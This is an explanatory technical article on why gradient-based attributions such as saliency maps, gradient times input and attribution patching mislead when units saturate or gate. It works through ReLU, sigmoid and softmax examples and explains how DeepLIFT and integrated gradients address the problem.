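# Gradient saturation and nonlinear gating as a source of misleading first-order attributions

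## What does a gradient attribution claim, and when is the claim false?

An attribution method gives each part of a neural network's input, or of its internal computation, a number for how much that part contributed to an output. The methods that need the least computation use the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each part. A first-order attribution multiplies the gradient at one point by the size of a change, which assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the change. In real networks the slope varies, so the score can be wrong. If the network is flat at the starting point and steep further on, a part with a large effect can get a score near zero. If it is steep at first and then levels off, the score is too large. Researchers found this problem in image classifiers, in work that led by 2017 to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. It came up again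 in large language models, where first-order scores are used to estimate the effect of replacing one internal signal with another.

### Networks, activations and slopes

A neural network is a composition of simple functions. In the simplest kind, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$ followed by $x_j = f(z_j)$. The network's activations are the values it computes between input and output.

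The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the local slope, the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly and the others alongside it stay fixed. By the chain rule, the slope from one unit to a later one is a sum over all the paths connecting them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the nonlinear functions along it. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input and computes the gradient for every activation at once, using roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass.

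Most of a network's nonlinearity comes from a few functions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The softmax exponentiates every entry of a list and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input.

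Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes an attention score for each pair of positions as the product of a query vector and a key vector, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. MLP layers, whose units are called neurons, process each position separately using weighted sums and a nonlinear function such as GELU. Each layer adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Before a vector enters a layer, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. The model finally produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

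### Scoring inputs

For a linear model the natural importance score is the coefficient times the value of the feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the deep network's analogue of the coefficient, which makes gradient times feature value a reasonable first attempt. A contribution also needs something to compare with. The reference input, which many papers call the baseline, stands for the absence of the features; for an image classifier it is often a black image. The first-order score of feature $i$ for an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$ is then

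$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a reference input of all zeros this is the method known as gradient times input.

Multiplying the gradient by the input measures how much each input contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to a change in that input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient alone ranks the second investment far ahead, which is the right ranking for deciding where to invest more money. But if the person has 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the capital. The products also add up to the predicted total of 115,000. This illustrates completeness, the property that attributions sum to the difference in output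 between the input and a reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that gradient times input satisfies completeness for linear functions; for nonlinear functions, this is not guaranteed.

### Scoring internal activations

Researchers use activation patching to test which heads, neurons or layers of a language model matter for its answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value, and the later layers recompute from there. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that layer's output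 carried information about the landmark. Because the two prompts share their language and form, the swap does not disturb how the model processes those features.

The run that receives the patch is the base run, and the run that supplies the replacement is the source run. Write $M$ for the number that sums up the output, as a function of the one activation under study while the rest of the base run stays as it was. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between two logits for this purpose, partly because the probability of the right answer can hide components that work against it. With $a$ for the activation in the base run and $d$ for the source activation minus the base activation, activation patching measures

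$$\Delta = M(a + d) - M(a).$$

Each measurement requires a separate forward pass for every component and every pair of prompts. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, so running the model once for each activation to explain one answer is impractical.

Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a first-order estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed to take the gradient of $M$ in the base run and multiply it by the change in the activation:

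$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot d.$$

Two forward passes supply the activations of both runs, one backward pass supplies all the gradients, and multiplying and adding these values gives every component's score. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The estimate takes about as much computation as four forward passes, which gives Nanda's figure of a 30,000-fold saving. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch coarse pieces first and split up only those that matter. The score of an attention layer's output is also the sum of its heads' scores. Exact effects need not add, because swapping one head can change the effect of swapping another.

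### Which run is the base run?

Most patching experiments pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted prompt that changes a key detail. Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues insert corrupted activations into the clean run. Either choice is valid, but they can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that needs two components, A and B, to carry the clean signal together. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but patching a corrupted A into the clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, the first patch restores the behaviour and the second has no effect.

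An estimate near zero for A in the corrupted base run would therefore be correct, because the exact effect of that patch is zero, even though A matters to the behaviour in a wider sense. Activation patching can itself miss components that matter, and a first-order estimate is in error only when it differs from the exact effect for the same pair of runs in the same direction. Results from papers with opposite base runs need careful comparison, both because the exact effects can differ and because the gradients are taken at different points.

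### The size of the error

The error has an exact expression. Let the activation travel in a straight line from $a$ to $a + d$, so that at time $t$ between 0 and 1 it stands at $a + td$. The output then changes at the rate $\nabla M(a+td)\cdot d$, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the total change is the integral of that rate:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + td)\cdot d\;dt.$$

Sarpong and Commey derive the same identity for the path from a reference input to an input. It holds for networks with ReLUs too, because isolated kinks do not affect the integral. Attribution patching uses the gradient at $t = 0$ and assumes that it stays the same all the way. Subtracting one from the other gives the error,

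$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \int_0^1 \left[\nabla M(a+td) - \nabla M(a)\right]\cdot d\;dt.$$

For a single number $a$, the error is the step times the difference between the average slope (the actual change in output divided by the change in input) and the local slope at the start. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the estimate is exact for any step size. For other functions, the estimate is wrong to the extent that the slope changes along the step, unless the changes cancel. Gradient times the difference from a reference input has an error of the same form if the step runs from the input to the reference, which flips the signs of both the step and the change in output.

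The sigmoid, for example, has slope $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$ at $a$, which is 0.25 at $a = 0$ and falls toward 0 in both directions.

| Step | Local slope at start | Average slope | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 2 to 0 | 0.105 | 0.190 | −0.210 | −0.381 |

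The estimate is off by about a third of one per cent for the small step, 8 per cent too large for the step to 1, and 31 per cent too large for the step to 2. The last row reverses the step in the third row, and there the estimate is only 55 per cent of the actual change. The same function and endpoints can therefore give an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on which endpoint is the base run.

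A gradient from the middle of the step gives a more accurate estimate here. The slope at 1 is 0.197, which gives an estimate of 0.393 against the true 0.381. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, reports that midpoint gradients also come close to the true effect at the readout. On mirrored sets, the error of base-run gradients there is, to leading order, −2 times the midpoint error. The sigmoid shows nearly the same ratio when the sizes of the base-run estimates in the two directions are averaged. Their average is 0.355, which is 0.026 too low, while the midpoint estimate is 0.012 too high. *Whose Effect Is It?* treats its test as only a partial answer to whether the first-order approximation is adequate, which the field still lists as an open question.

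In a real network, $M$ contains everything between the patched activation and the output. A change in slope anywhere in $M$ affects the integral, so even a linear component can receive a bad score. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) approximate the error by the curvature of $M$ as a whole at the starting point, and trace most of it to the later layers.

### Why a missed component costs more than a false alarm

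How much an error matters depends on what people do with the scores. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which more rigorous tests then check. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a fixed routine in which they estimate the effect of every component, sort the components by the size of the estimate, and go down the list measuring exact effects with activation patching. A false positive is an unimportant component with a high score, and it takes only one forward pass to rule out. A false negative is a component with a large true effect but a low score, and it is much harder to catch. If the third most important neuron in a model is ranked 50,000th, an experimenter who checks the top thousand will miss it, and nothing in the results will show that it is missing. To be sure of finding it, the experimenter would have to measure nearly every component, which the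 estimate was meant to avoid.

For this reason, Kramár and colleagues judge methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. They did not assess how common false positives are or how closely the estimated effects match the true ones. Their results therefore support using attribution patching as a filter, but leave open how far one can trust an unchecked score. Many uses of attribution have no checking step. A pixel heatmap of an image, for example, is usually the final product, so a false positive in it misleads as much as a false negative.

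Checking only the components at the top of the list can also miss the largest errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared estimates with exact effects in GPT-2 and found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. An experimenter can catch such a component early if its estimate, though too small, still ranks near the top. If its gradient in the base run is zero, its estimate is zero however much its activation changes, so it stays at the bottom of the list.

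## How can an input that matters have a zero gradient?

Critics of gradient attributions focused on one practice, the saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for a class. In a linear classifier with the score $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ for an image $I$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. So they computed the gradient of the class score with one backward pass and gave each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel on the map affects the score a great deal, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

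A gradient can hold real information about an image. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient-based saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network had learned from image labels alone, without object locations, and its boxes had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. But a gradient only approximates the effect of small changes to the image, and finding which pixels produced the score means explaining a large change, from an image without the object to one with it. A saliency map also doesn't multiply the gradient by the size of the change, but where the gradient is zero, the product would be zero anyway.

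### Units that go flat

The ReLU is the simplest case. Its slope is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a unit whose weighted input is −2. The unit's output is zero, and so is its gradient with respect to every feature that feeds it, although a change that raised the weighted input above zero would switch the unit on. A ReLU can also change the network's output by switching off. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give an example with two inputs. When both are 0, a ReLU in the middle of the network outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is off and the network outputs 0.1. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 therefore lowers the output by 0.4, but both gradients are zero at (−1, −1).

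GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, has no flat stretch, but it is nearly flat for very negative inputs. At an input of −3, its slope is about −0.012. If the input then moves to 3, the output rises by 3.00, but the first-order estimate of the change is −0.07, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

Sundararajan and colleagues reduced the problem to a network with one input and one ReLU,

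$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output changes by 1. Only $x$ could have caused this change, but the slope at 2 is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because 2 times 0 is still 0. The slope at 0 is 1, so using it to estimate the change over a step of 2 gives 2, twice the true change. The average slope over the step is one half, which is not the slope at either endpoint.

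Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement called Sensitivity(a): if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Gradients violate this requirement, and Sarpong and Commey extend the finding to any place where a function is locally flat. The requirement is weak because it only rules out a score of exactly zero. A score of 0.001 for a feature that changed the output by 1 would satisfy it but be nearly as misleading as a score of zero.

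A sigmoid produces scores of that size. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its output, and falls from a maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. If the input moves from 0 to 5, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.993, a change of 0.493. But the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change in input gives an estimate of 0.033, about 7 per cent of the actual change in output.

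The harm from saturation depends on where the sigmoid sits in the network. If it is the last function, it shrinks every input's gradient by the same factor, so the scores are too small but their order stays the same. If it is a hidden unit, it shrinks only the gradients that pass through it, and an input that acts through it drops in the ranking below inputs that act through steeper units. An inactive ReLU is the extreme case, since the gradient through it is zero.

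### Probability, log-probability or logit

A classifier with many classes, like a language model choosing among tokens, ends in a softmax. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ for its probability, and $c$ for the class under study. The probability $p_c$ has slope $p_c(1-p_c)$ in its own logit, just like the sigmoid, and slope $-p_c p_j$ in the logit of a rival class. By the chain rule, its gradient for an input $x_i$ is

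$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The bracket is the slope of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the slopes of the other classes' logits. The factor in front is the same for every input, so all the scores shrink together when the classifier is nearly certain and this factor is close to zero.

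Many researchers use the logarithm of the probability instead. Dividing the expression above by $p_c$ gives the gradient of $\log p_c$, which has the same bracket and the factor $1 - p_c$, so the two outputs rank the inputs identically within one run. When the probability is small, however, it is almost flat in its own logit, while the log-probability is not. At $p_c = 0.001$, their slopes are 0.001 and 0.999. Near certainty, both are flat. The logit always has a slope of 1 in itself, so the final function adds no saturation to it.

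The choice can determine whether a first-order estimate is accurate. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits, $z_c - z_j$, moves between 6 and −2, so the probability of class $c$ moves between 0.998 and 0.119. If the rest of the network is linear, the estimates are as follows.

| Output | From 6 to −2: estimate | True change | From −2 to 6: estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
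| Probability | −0.020 | −0.878 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| Log-probability | −0.020 | −2.124 | 7.046 | 2.124 |
| Logit difference | −8 | −8 | 8 | 8 |

The probability estimate from the confident end is 2 per cent of the effect, and the log-probability estimate is 1 per cent. From the other end, the log-probability estimate is more than three times too large, because the slope starts at 0.88 and then falls. The probability estimate from that end happens to be nearly right, because the curve first steepens and then flattens, and the two errors almost cancel. The logit-difference estimate is exact from both ends.

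Simonyan and colleagues already avoided the softmax in 2013, though for another reason. In a companion experiment, they generated images that maximised a class's raw score. They didn't maximise its probability because optimisation can raise that by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) adds an argument that applies even to methods with completeness. Suppose the output is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 0 in the reference. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, and each input gets 0.25. The score of $x_1$ has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled, so the paper attributes the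 logit instead of the sigmoid output.

Raw logits can also give misleading attributions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input that raises all logits equally gets a high score for the class without affecting the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an input's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to the class under study. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits as the output for activation patching, which also removes the shared part. Neither method corrects for units in earlier layers whose gradient is zero.

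### Flat slopes and redundant inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of two inputs that computes

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

for inputs that are not negative. A ReLU computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and the output is $1 - h$. At the point (1, 1) the ReLU is off and both gradients are zero. But at this point deleting either input alone, by setting it to 0, also leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there. Shrikumar and colleagues describe both results as failures to model saturation. They have separate causes, which become visible if the same total of 2 is divided unevenly.

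| Starting point | Change | First-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | both to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1.5, 0.5), deleting $x_1$ halves the output, but the gradient-based estimate of the effect is zero. This is saturation, and an experimenter can find the effect by deleting $x_1$ and running the network again. At (1, 1), deleting $x_1$ doesn't change the output, so the estimate of zero is correct. Redundancy hides the importance of $x_1$ here, and replacing every gradient with an exact measurement of a single deletion would not reveal it. Only deleting both inputs together does, and the first-order estimate for that change is wrong.

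This matters when effects are estimated first and then checked by activation patching. Checking further down the list can recover a component that saturation has hidden, but it takes more forward passes. It cannot recover one of two redundant components, because the check also returns zero. Testing all pairs would recover it, but GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which make 719,400 pairs. Swapping the base run, so that components are restored rather than removed, takes far less work, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's case of two components that are each enough alone. With both inputs at 0, restoring $x_1$ to 1 raises the output by 1. The slope at (0, 0) is also 1, so the estimate is correct. The estimate for restoring both inputs is 2, which is again twice the true change.

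Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made a related point about deletion experiments in 2016. Deleting a feature can change the score only a little if the feature is an alternative to the others, or a lot if it works only together with them. Attribution methods that satisfy completeness avoid assigning zero to both inputs, and both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give each input 0.5 at (1, 1).

### A ReLU threshold and the opposite error

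A flat stretch can also make a score far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, and a reference input of 0. At $x = 9.99$, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so gradient times input is 10.01, about a thousand times the actual change in the output. Including the bias's contribution of −10 would correct the total, but a heatmap of the inputs does not show the bias.

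This function has the reverse shape of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It is flat at first and steep at the input, so its slope at the input is greater than its average slope. The threshold also makes the scores unstable, because two almost identical inputs on either side of it receive very different scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues saw the consequence in a genomics simulation. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters, planted motifs (short patterns that proteins bind to) in them, and trained a network to detect which motifs were present. A good importance score should rise steadily with how strongly a piece of the sequence matches the motif. Gradient times input instead rose suddenly at a match strength (a log-odds score) of about 7 and hardly distinguished between matches stronger than that. As a result, some weak chance matches scored too high.

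### Saturation in a trained image classifier

Small examples prove that gradients can fail, but not that they fail in networks people use. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) provided key early evidence on that question in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They studied Inception, a 22-layer image classifier with the GoogLeNet architecture, which uses a softmax to assign a 224-by-224-pixel photograph to one of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

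They began with a photograph that Inception classified as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. For each pixel, they added up the absolute gradients of that probability over the three colour channels. Most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether these background pixels mattered to the network in some unexpected way or the gradient was a poor measure of importance, they blacked out the regions to the left and above. The top class stayed the same and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the regions were irrelevant to the classification and that the gradient had failed to measure their importance.

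Measured in log-odds, the background did have some effect, as mild evidence against the camera. The odds in favour of "reflex camera" rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1, an increase of 0.6 in log-odds. This still supports the paper's main point, since a viewer would assume the highlighted pixels were the reason for the answer, and the probability of that answer rose without them. But "irrelevant" is too strong, and the probability barely changed partly because the softmax was saturated.

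The softmax cannot explain the whole map either. At a probability of 0.9938, the common factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.0062, about one-fortieth of its maximum. This shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how the pixels rank. The background could have gained its rank through the rival classes' logits, which also affect the gradient of a probability, or because flat units inside the network suppressed the gradients of the camera's own pixels.

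Sundararajan and colleagues then measured how common saturation was. They took 30 random ImageNet images and multiplied each image's pixel intensities by a factor $\alpha$, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). For each image, they plotted the probability of the class that scored highest on the original. All 30 curves flattened as $\alpha$ increased, most of them by $\alpha = 0.2$. This happened even for images whose final probability was well below 1, where the softmax is not near its maximum.

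A softmax output has to level off somewhere, so they also plotted the scores before the softmax, and those flattened too. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) show the same pattern in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, with an image whose logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 by $\alpha = 0.2$ and changes little afterwards. Switching from probabilities to logits therefore removes the flattening caused by the softmax, but not the flattening that occurs before it in these classifiers.

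Sundararajan and colleagues also compared the activations of Inception's intermediate layers for the dimmed image with those for the full image. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance between the two was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6. Cosine distance measures only the angle between two vectors, so this is weaker evidence of saturation than it appears. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dimming an image scales every activation by the same factor, so the angle stays at zero even without saturation. They report that the ordinary distance between the vectors flattened as well, which is stronger evidence because in such a network it would shrink at a steady rate until $\alpha = 1$.

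The scaling curves also need careful reading. The slope of the curve at $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x),$$

which at $\alpha = 1$ is the sum of all the gradient times input scores. A flat curve at the full image therefore means that these scores add up to nearly zero, even though the probability has risen from about 0 to as much as 0.99. Completeness fails by almost the entire amount. The curve does not establish that each pixel's gradient is small, since large positive and negative scores could cancel. For the camera image, Sundararajan and colleagues did check the average magnitude of the pixel gradients. It was much larger at low $\alpha$ and nearly zero at high $\alpha$. The location of the gradients changed too: in the dim images the most important pixels lay on the camera, and the region above it gained importance only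 as the image brightened. A saliency map hides the loss of magnitude, because the usual display rescales the brightest pixel to full brightness however small its gradient is.

The curves could also be flat because the network is robust to brightness and recognises a camera as well in dim light as in bright light. Sundararajan and colleagues expect Inception to have this robustness, since its training set presumably contains some dark photographs, though they mention it to defend using dimmed images, not to question saturation. The gradient at the full image is still uninformative about the step from black, but the experiment varies only brightness, and a flat response to brightness is desirable.

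The effect also appeared in networks that don't take images as input. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, saturation occurred only over the last tenth of the path, from $\alpha = 0.9$ to 1. The researchers also tested a language model built on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They scaled the vectors that represent the first ten words of 20 passages and recorded the probability of the next word. All but one of the curves turned flat near the full input. One passage begins "the shareholders claimed more", and the model gives the next word, "than", a probability of 0.53. The gradient scores of the four preceding words are all below 0.006 in size, and "more", the word that best predicts "than", has a slightly negative score. At a probability of 0.53, the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.249, almost its maximum of 0.25. The flatness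 in this example therefore comes from inside the model, where small changes to these words hardly move the logit of "than" relative to the logits of other words.

Not every network behaves like this. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 99.2 per cent accuracy. They then used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to erase, up to a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a reference input to the actual input instead of using only the gradient at the actual input. They infer that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST. The inference is indirect, because it rests on the similar performance of two methods on a single task, but it is a reason not to assume that every accurate classifier is saturated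 at its inputs.

### Small gradients during training

Saturation was a familiar problem in training before it became one in attribution. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained networks of sigmoid units from random starting weights and tracked the activations. In a network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to 0 and stayed there until about the 100th pass through the training data. A network with five hidden layers never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the early layers compute nothing useful at first, so training pushes the last hidden layer's outputs toward 0 to stop them from disturbing the prediction. The sigmoid is flat there, which blocks the gradients that the earlier layers need to improve.

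Training uses the slope of the error with respect to the weights, while an attribution uses the slope of the output with respect to an input or activation, with the weights fixed. Flat units can shrink both slopes, but a gradient can also be small during training without any flat units. To get the slopes for the weights, the backward pass first computes the slope of the error with respect to each unit's input. Glorot and Bengio calculated that the variance of this slope falls to a third at each layer on the way back, given the usual random starting weights, layers of equal size and units still in their linear range. After five layers, the slope is typically about 16 times smaller. If the network is linear, however, a small slope means an equally small effect on the output, and a first-order attribution is exact.

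Saturation hinders training, yet Inception was both saturated and accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well enough, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. They report no measurements taken during training to test this.

The usual training objective makes the hypothesis plausible for the output layer. Classifiers learn by minimising $-\log p_c$ for the correct class, whose slope with respect to the correct logit has size $1 - p_c$. While the network gives the right answer a low probability, the slope is near 1 and training proceeds quickly. Glorot and Bengio likewise found fewer plateaus with this objective than with a squared error. Once the probability is close to 1, the slope is close to 0. This does not harm training, because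 little remains to be learned from that example, but researchers usually ask for an explanation at this point. The argument does not extend to the flat logits and intermediate layers in Inception, because nothing in the objective requires a logit to stop rising when the image gets brighter.

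## How do DeepLIFT and integrated gradients get round a flat gradient?

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both replace the slope at one point with an average slope between a reference input and the actual input. DeepLIFT averages separately at each nonlinear unit and then combines the results, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network as the input moves from the reference to its actual value. Shrikumar and colleagues presented the first version of DeepLIFT in 2016 and added a second rule for nonlinear units in their main paper the following year.

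### DeepLIFT: an average slope at every unit

DeepLIFT first runs the network on the reference input and records the activation of every unit. It then does the same for the actual input. If a unit has activation $t$ on the actual input and $t^0$ on the reference, its difference-from-reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The method divides the output's difference among the inputs $x_i$, and their contributions $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ must satisfy

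$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

This is completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Dividing a contribution by the change in its input gives the multiplier,

$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x},$$

which does the job of a slope but covers a finite change. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

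$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\; m(y_j \to z).$$

A single backward pass can therefore compute the multipliers of all inputs, just as it computes gradients.

DeepLIFT then needs a rule for each kind of unit. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a function of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the average slope between the unit's two states. This ratio is numerically unstable when the two states nearly coincide, so DeepLIFT then uses the ordinary gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that the Rescale rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinear function's local slope replaced by its average slope. A programmer can implement it by overriding the local slopes in a standard library.

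The saturated network $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ illustrates the rule. It computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and outputs $1 - h$. With (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each input to the network's output is also 0.5. Each input changes by 1 and therefore gets a score of 0.5, although its gradient at (1, 1) is zero. At (1.5, 0.5), the same multiplier gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

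The rule also removes the jump in the attribution score at a ReLU threshold. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with reference 0 and input 10.01, the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, so the score is 0.01, which equals the change in the output. Gradient times input gave a score of 10.01.

### Inputs that cancel each other

Attributions based on an average slope can still be zero for an input that matters. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), its output rises from 0 to 1. The value entering the ReLU moves from 0 to −2, so the ReLU stays off and its multiplier is zero. Under the Rescale rule, $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 through its direct connection and $x_2$ gets 0, even though the output would have stayed at 0 if $x_2$ had.

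Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It splits the change entering the ReLU into a positive part, here +1 from $x_1$, and a negative part, here −3 from $x_2$. It measures each part's effect on its own and after the other part has been added, then averages the two. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1 on its own and by 0 after the negative part, for an average of 0.5. The negative part has no effect on its own but lowers the output by 1 after the positive part, for an average of −0.5. The final subtraction flips the signs of these averages, so $x_1$'s total falls from 1 to 0.5 and $x_2$ receives +0.5.

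The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among participants by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. RevealCancel averages over the orders of only two groups at each unit, so it approximates the Shapley value with far less computation.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the Rescale rule here, 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either this division or an equal one. Scores of 1 and 0 show which input limits the output at (1, 3), where a small change to $x_2$ has no effect. But removing either input takes the output to 0, so equal scores are more useful to someone who wants to know which inputs are necessary for the output.

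RevealCancel can produce noisier scores than the Rescale rule. When a unit with positive and negative inputs stays off in both the actual and reference runs, Rescale passes no importance back through it, but RevealCancel may pass back both a positive and a negative contribution, even if those inputs were only noise.

### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested these rules on MNIST by erasing pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels with the largest positive differences and measured how far the log-odds shifted toward the target. Across 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative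 signals during the backward pass. DeepLIFT did worse when they replaced RevealCancel with the Rescale rule on various layers.

Saturation appears to be uncommon on MNIST, so DeepLIFT's advantage there probably comes from treating positive and negative contributions separately. The result is therefore weak evidence that using average slopes solves the problem of flat gradients.

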